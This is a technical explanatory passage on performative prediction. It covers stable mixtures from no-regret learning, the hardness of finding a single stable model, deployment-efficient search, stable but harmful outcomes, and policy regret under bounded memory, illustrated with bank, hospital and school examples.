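A guarantee that assumes a limit on how much the data shift protects a bank only while the shift stays within that limit. Another kind of guarantee needs no such limit, because it holds however people react to the model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, a 2026 paper by Gabriele Farina and Juan Carlos Perdomo, gives this kind of guarantee by making the goal a stable mixture of models instead of a single stable model.

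To use a mixture μ, the bank draws a model θ from μ at random, deploys it and collects data from D(θ). The mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data collected in this way:

E[ℓ(z; θ)] ≤ E[ℓ(z; θ′)] for every θ′, where θ follows μ and z follows D(θ).

The stability gap is the largest amount by which any θ′ violates this inequality. A stable model is a mixture that always draws the same model and has a gap of zero.

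The method works with any no-regret algorithm, meaning one whose static regret (its regret against the best single model in hindsight) grows more slowly than the number of rounds T. Many standard algorithms guarantee this even against an opponent who sees each model before choosing the loss. The bank runs such an algorithm for T rounds, then draws from the T models it deployed with equal probability. On average over runs, this mixture has a stability gap of at most Regret/T for any D(θ).

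### Predictions on either side of a threshold

Suppose doctors treat a type of patient if the predicted risk θ is above ½, and treatment always works. The outcome is then 0 (healthy) if θ > ½ and 1 (ill) otherwise. As the first section showed for this kind of jump, no single prediction is stable. If the hospital retrains on the latest data, its prediction alternates between 0 and 1 and is completely wrong every time.

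If the hospital instead fits each prediction to all past data, starting from ½, it then predicts 1, ½, ⅔, ½, ⅗, ½, 4/7 and so on. Every second prediction is ½, so doctors don't treat and the patients fall ill. The predictions in between are above ½, so doctors treat and the patients stay healthy. Half of all outcomes are therefore 1, and the best single prediction for the pooled data is ½, with a squared error of 0.25.

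| Rounds | Stability gap, latest data only | Stability gap, all past data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.119 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.018 |
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.0024 |

The mixture is also close to performatively optimal here, because no prediction has a risk below 0.25. But it leaves half the patients untreated, while a prediction just above ½ would keep every patient healthy at almost the same squared error.

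### The proof

The proof compares the learner with an arbitrary fixed model θ*. Let a_t be the loss of θ_t minus the loss of θ* on the data point z_t that the learner actually sees in round t. Let ā_t be the expected value of this difference over all the data points that D(θ_t) could have produced. The mixture's disadvantage relative to θ* is the average of ā_t over the T rounds, which splits into two parts:

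average of ā_t = average of (ā_t − a_t) + average of a_t.

The right-hand part is at most Regret/T, since the regret bound covers every fixed model on the data points that occurred. The other part is due to chance. The learner fixes θ_t before z_t is drawn, so ā_t − a_t has an expected value of zero, given everything that happened before. Such a sequence, called a martingale difference sequence, behaves like a gambler's winnings in a series of fair bets, where the stakes may depend on earlier results but the expected total is still zero. In expectation, this leaves only the regret term.

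The population's reaction affects the proof only through the data points. The reaction can be abrupt or arbitrarily strong, because the regret bound holds even against an opponent who reacts to each model in the worst possible way.

How fast the gap shrinks depends on the loss. Let G be the largest possible gradient and R the greatest distance between two permitted models. For convex losses, gradient descent on one data point per round gives a gap of at most

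1.5GR/√T.

For γ-strongly convex losses, both gradient descent and fitting to all past data give at most

G²/(2γ) × (1 + log T)/T.

In the hospital example, G = γ = 2, so the bound after 100 rounds is 0.056, about three times the actual gap. These rates apply to the average over possible runs. For a single run, the paper's high-probability bound adds a term of order 1/√T, and it is an open question whether the faster rate can also hold with high probability.

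The theorem's guarantee can fail when the loss isn't convex. Farina and Perdomo construct a problem with predictions θ between 0 and 1 and the loss 1 − (z − θ)², in which every mixture has a gap of at least ¼. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a neural network's weights, because the loss usually isn't convex in them.

### Memory, outside change and other learners

The proof allows the distribution in round t to be any D_t that depends on all the models so far and on outside events, as long as the learner chooses θ_t before the data point is drawn. The same model can therefore produce different data in different rounds. The same two terms still bound the gap between the learner's average loss and that of the best single model on the same data. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* calls the result a performatively stable sequence. The bound covers populations that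 adjust gradually as well as Lee and Zrnic's mixture of reacting and outside groups.

A stable sequence guarantees less than a stable mixture. If D(θ) is fixed, the bank can keep drawing models from the mixture and expect it to remain stable. With memory or outside change, the old models may produce different data when the bank deploys them again, so the guarantee covers only the deployments that have already happened. The population may also keep changing, whereas it stops changing in the stable pairs of Brown and colleagues.

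Outside change also makes a single model an easy benchmark to match. Suppose the default rate rises by 0.1 points a quarter for ten years, whatever the bank does. If the bank fits its model to all past data, its prediction is 2 points too low by the end, and its mean squared error over the ten years is 1.38. The best single prediction has an error of 1.33, which is only slightly lower, so the bank's sequence of predictions counts as nearly stable. Retraining on only the latest quarter would have reduced the error to 0.01.

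With several learners, the proof applies to each one separately. If they all run no-regret algorithms, no learner could do much better on the data from the whole run by switching to a single model. This result doesn't need Narang and colleagues' limit on the learners' combined sensitivity. But the stable mixture is over rounds, and each round contains one model from every learner. To keep using it, rival banks would have to coordinate their draws so that they all returned to the same past round.

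Even for a single bank, the right way to randomise depends on what people react to. If people react only to the prediction made about them, as students might to a dropout warning, the bank or school can draw a separate model for each person. Loan applicants who prepare in advance would react to the lottery over models as a whole, which D(θ) doesn't describe, so the bank would have to draw one model per round and announce it.

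### The difficulty of finding a single stable model

Mixtures matter partly because a single stable model can be hard to find even when one exists. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove the hardness result mentioned in the first section in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*. Once εβ/γ is slightly above 1, finding a stable model is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, even for squared loss and data that shift linearly with the model. How far above 1 it must be depends on the accuracy required. For an accuracy of 0.001 in their measure, a value of about 1.07 is enough.

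One of their constructions disguises an arbitrary fixed-point problem as retraining. Let T(θ) be any continuous function that maps the permitted models to permitted models, and suppose that deploying θ produces the outcome

z = (1 − λ)θ + λT(θ).

Under squared loss, the best fit to z is z itself. A model is therefore stable exactly when T(θ) = θ, so any method that finds stable models also finds fixed points of T. A small λ keeps the sensitivity close to 1. Anagnostides and colleagues also show that any method that learns about the population by refitting needs exponentially many refits in the worst case. This result doesn't depend on unproved assumptions about computation.

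The problem is hard because the model has many parameters. With a single parameter and a continuous response, the bank could find a stable model by repeatedly halving an interval. A mixture avoids the difficulty because only its average has to be stable, not the individual models in it.

### Using fewer deployments

A no-regret algorithm may need thousands of deployments to bring the gap down to 0.001, too many for a bank that updates its model quarterly. The method in Farina and Perdomo's *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* needs only p log(1/a) deployments, ignoring smaller factors, to reach a gap of a for a model with p parameters. They also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case when a is at most 1/p.

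Their method deploys a model near the middle of the remaining range and measures the average gradient of its loss on the data it produces. The gradient shows which side contains better-fitting models, and the method discards the other side. After enough cuts, it computes the mixture's weights from the recorded gradients, without deploying any more models.

With one parameter, this method amounts to bisection. In the hospital example, it first deploys ½, which makes patients ill, so it discards everything below ½. It then deploys ¾, which keeps them healthy, so it discards everything above ¾. It continues with ⅝, 9/16 and so on. After ten deployments, an equal mixture of the first and the last has a gap of about 0.0005, which is smaller than the gap left by fitting to all past data for 1,000 rounds.

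If εβ/γ is at most 1, the bank can replace the mixture with the average of its models, which is also stable. This holds even when εβ/γ is exactly 1, where ordinary retraining can fail.

The savings depend on a fixed D(θ), because the method never revisits what it has discarded. Suppose the doctors raise their cutoff from ½ to 0.8 after the fifth deployment. By then the search covers only predictions between 0.5 and 0.53, all of which now leave patients untreated. The search ends near 0.53 although every patient falls ill, and the gap is 0.22. Farina and Perdomo leave open whether a similar method could work with memory or several learners.

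### Stable but bad

Stability compares models on the data that the learner's choices produced. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* uses its result to explain why common learning procedures don't cause runaway feedback. The explanation is convincing when a higher prediction lowers the outcome. Suppose a school's dropout rate is 10 − 1.5θ percent, because teachers help more when the predicted rate θ is higher. Starting from θ = 3, retraining on only the latest data gives predictions of 5.5, 1.75, 7.375 and ever larger swings around the stable value of 4. Fitting to all past data gives 5.5, 3.63, 3.94 and 3.98, because including the old data makes each correction smaller.

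*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) proves that retraining on the average of the last two datasets converges for a somewhat wider class of problems than retraining on only the latest one. The paper measures sensitivity differently, and in its setting the limit on the feedback rises from 1 to about 1.155.

Including old data in training doesn't help when predictions are too strongly self-fulfilling. Suppose the default rate is 1 + 1.5θ percent, where θ is the bank's predicted rate in percent and must lie between 0 and 10. Starting from 0, retraining on the latest data reaches the upper limit in five refits, and fitting to all past data reaches it in 28. At that limit the default rate is 16% and the squared error is 36, but the prediction is stable because no permitted prediction is closer to 16%. If the bank had always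 predicted 0, the default rate would have been 1% and the squared error 1. The only stable model therefore has the highest performative risk of any permitted model, and a no-regret algorithm leads the bank to it.

This can also happen when feedback is weaker. In the construction from *Outside the Echo Chamber*, deploying θ produces the outcome 0.75θ, and the loss is θ²/2 − θz. Retraining multiplies θ by 0.75 each round, so it converges to 0, where the performative risk, −θ²/4, is highest.

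Forecasts can also be bad despite being right on average. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) returns to Morgenstern's question of whether accurate public forecasts are possible. Unlike the 1954 proofs, its method doesn't require the reaction to a forecast to be continuous. It finds accurate forecasts efficiently if the forecaster may randomise and forecasts affect only outcomes, not people's features. These forecasts can match outcomes on average both overall and within many subgroups, which can make them stable for yes-or-no outcomes under squared loss.

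In one of Perdomo's examples, an event is one percentage point more likely than forecast if the forecast is at most 50%, and one point less likely otherwise. No single forecast matches the event's probability, but choosing at random, with equal odds, between 50% and a number just above it is right on average. The expected squared error of this random forecast is 0.25, practically the highest possible, while always forecasting 0% has an error of 0.01. Perdomo points out that the random forecast, though right on average, explains none of the variation in outcomes.

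### Policy regret

A bank that wants to know how another model would have done needs a different comparison. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, define policy regret as the learner's total loss minus the loss it would have had by using the best single action throughout, with the environment reacting to that action from the start. If f_t(x₁, …, x_t) is the loss in round t after the actions x₁ to x_t, the policy regret is

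Σ f_t(x₁, …, x_t) − min over y of Σ f_t(y, …, y).

In the standard regret that they criticise, the second sum contains f_t(x₁, …, x_{t−1}, y) instead. This evaluates y in an environment that has reacted to the learner's past actions rather than to y. The stability guarantee also holds the current round's reaction fixed, since it scores every model on data that θ_t produced.

Policy regret uses the default rates a prediction would have caused, rather than the recorded rates. In the recession example from the section on slow populations, keeping the prediction at 5 looked more than twice as bad on the recorded rates as on the rates it would have caused.

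Arora and colleagues note that a learner can keep its standard regret low by provoking the environment into treating every action equally badly. It then learns only "how to make its competitors look bad". *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) likewise finds that standard regret has no natural interpretation when the environment adapts. Performative stability arguably provides one, since low regret means that the bank's data give it little reason to switch to another single model. But low regret doesn't show whether the bank should have collected different data.

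No learner can guarantee low policy regret if losses can depend on all of its past actions. Suppose a learner's first action is y with probability q. If it is, the loss is 1 in every later round, whatever the learner does; otherwise the loss is always 0. The learner's expected policy regret is then about qT, because always playing any other action would have given zero loss. Its standard regret is zero, since from the second round on all actions have the same loss. A bank would be in this position if its first scoring rule permanently destroyed its customers' trust. No learning algorithm could restore that trust, and the bank can't find out which rule to avoid without trying one.

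### Bounded memory

The problem becomes solvable if losses depend only on the current action and the previous m actions. The learner groups rounds into batches of length τ, repeats one action throughout each batch, and gives the batch's average loss to an ordinary no-regret algorithm as if the batch were a single round. After the first m rounds of a batch, the losses no longer depend on actions from earlier batches, so they are the same as if the learner had always used the current action.

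If the ordinary algorithm has regret R(J) after J rounds and losses lie between 0 and 1, the policy regret is at most

τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

Long batches increase the first term because they leave fewer chances to learn, while short batches increase the second because most of each batch passes before the effects of earlier choices wear off. When R(J) is of order √J, as it is for a choice among finitely many actions, the best batch length is of order T^(1/3) and the policy regret is of order T^(2/3). For convex losses over a continuous range of models, Arora and colleagues get policy regret of order T^(4/5) for a learner that sees only its own loss.

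If R(J) = √J and m = 1, the bound for 1,000 rounds in batches of 10 is 100 + 100 + 10 = 210, or 0.21 per round. For a million rounds in batches of 100, it is about 0.02 per round. A website might run a million rounds, but a bank that updates quarterly would need 250 years to run 1,000.

The same argument applies when a population's memory fades but never disappears completely. If the population moves a fifth of the way to its new distribution each round, the old distribution's share after k rounds is 0.8^k. These shares add up to at most 4 over a batch, which gives the bound with m = 4.

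*Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) shows that if losses may also drift, the best possible growth rate of policy regret is T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. The table gives the best achievable rates for finitely many actions.

| What the environment remembers | Learner sees every action's loss | Learner sees only its own loss |
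|---|---|---|
| Nothing | √T | √T |
| Only whether the learner just switched, at a fixed cost | √T | T^(2/3) |
| At least the last two actions | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
| Everything | T | T |

A bank is closer to the right-hand column, because it can't see the data that other models would have produced.

The proof for switching costs combines memory with outside change. The losses of two actions rise and fall together like a random walk, with a small constant difference between them. A learner that stays with one action sees only the random walk, so it has to switch to find out which action is better, and every switch adds to its loss. If the losses are instead independent draws from a fixed distribution, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues achieve regret close to √T with very few switches. Outside drift thus increases the regret of learning from a population that remembers.

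### Which assumptions each goal needs

If the bank only wants to know that no other fixed model would have done noticeably better on its past data, bounded, convex losses and a no-regret algorithm are enough, and it needs no assumption about how the data depend on history. If it wants to keep using the resulting mixture of models, or to find one in few deployments, old models must continue to produce the same data as before.

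Converging efficiently to a single stable model requires the stricter conditions from the earlier sections. The data must respond weakly and smoothly to the deployed model and depend weakly enough on their history. If the stable model moves, its movement must also be limited.

The bank can come close to what the best fixed model would have achieved from the start only if the population forgets the bank's mistakes and there are enough rounds for that to happen. The feedback doesn't have to be weak, so this is still possible in the default-rate example with ε = 1.5. A learner with low policy regret would eventually keep its predictions near 0 there, because it evaluates each prediction by the defaults that follow.

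Even with zero policy regret, the bank may not have done as well as possible, because policy regret compares it only with fixed models. A bank that knows the transition map can do better by adjusting its prediction to the current default rate, as in the section on slow populations. To compete with such a policy, a learner has to know or estimate how the population moves from one state to the next, and it can't get that knowledge from guarantees that assume nothing about the response.
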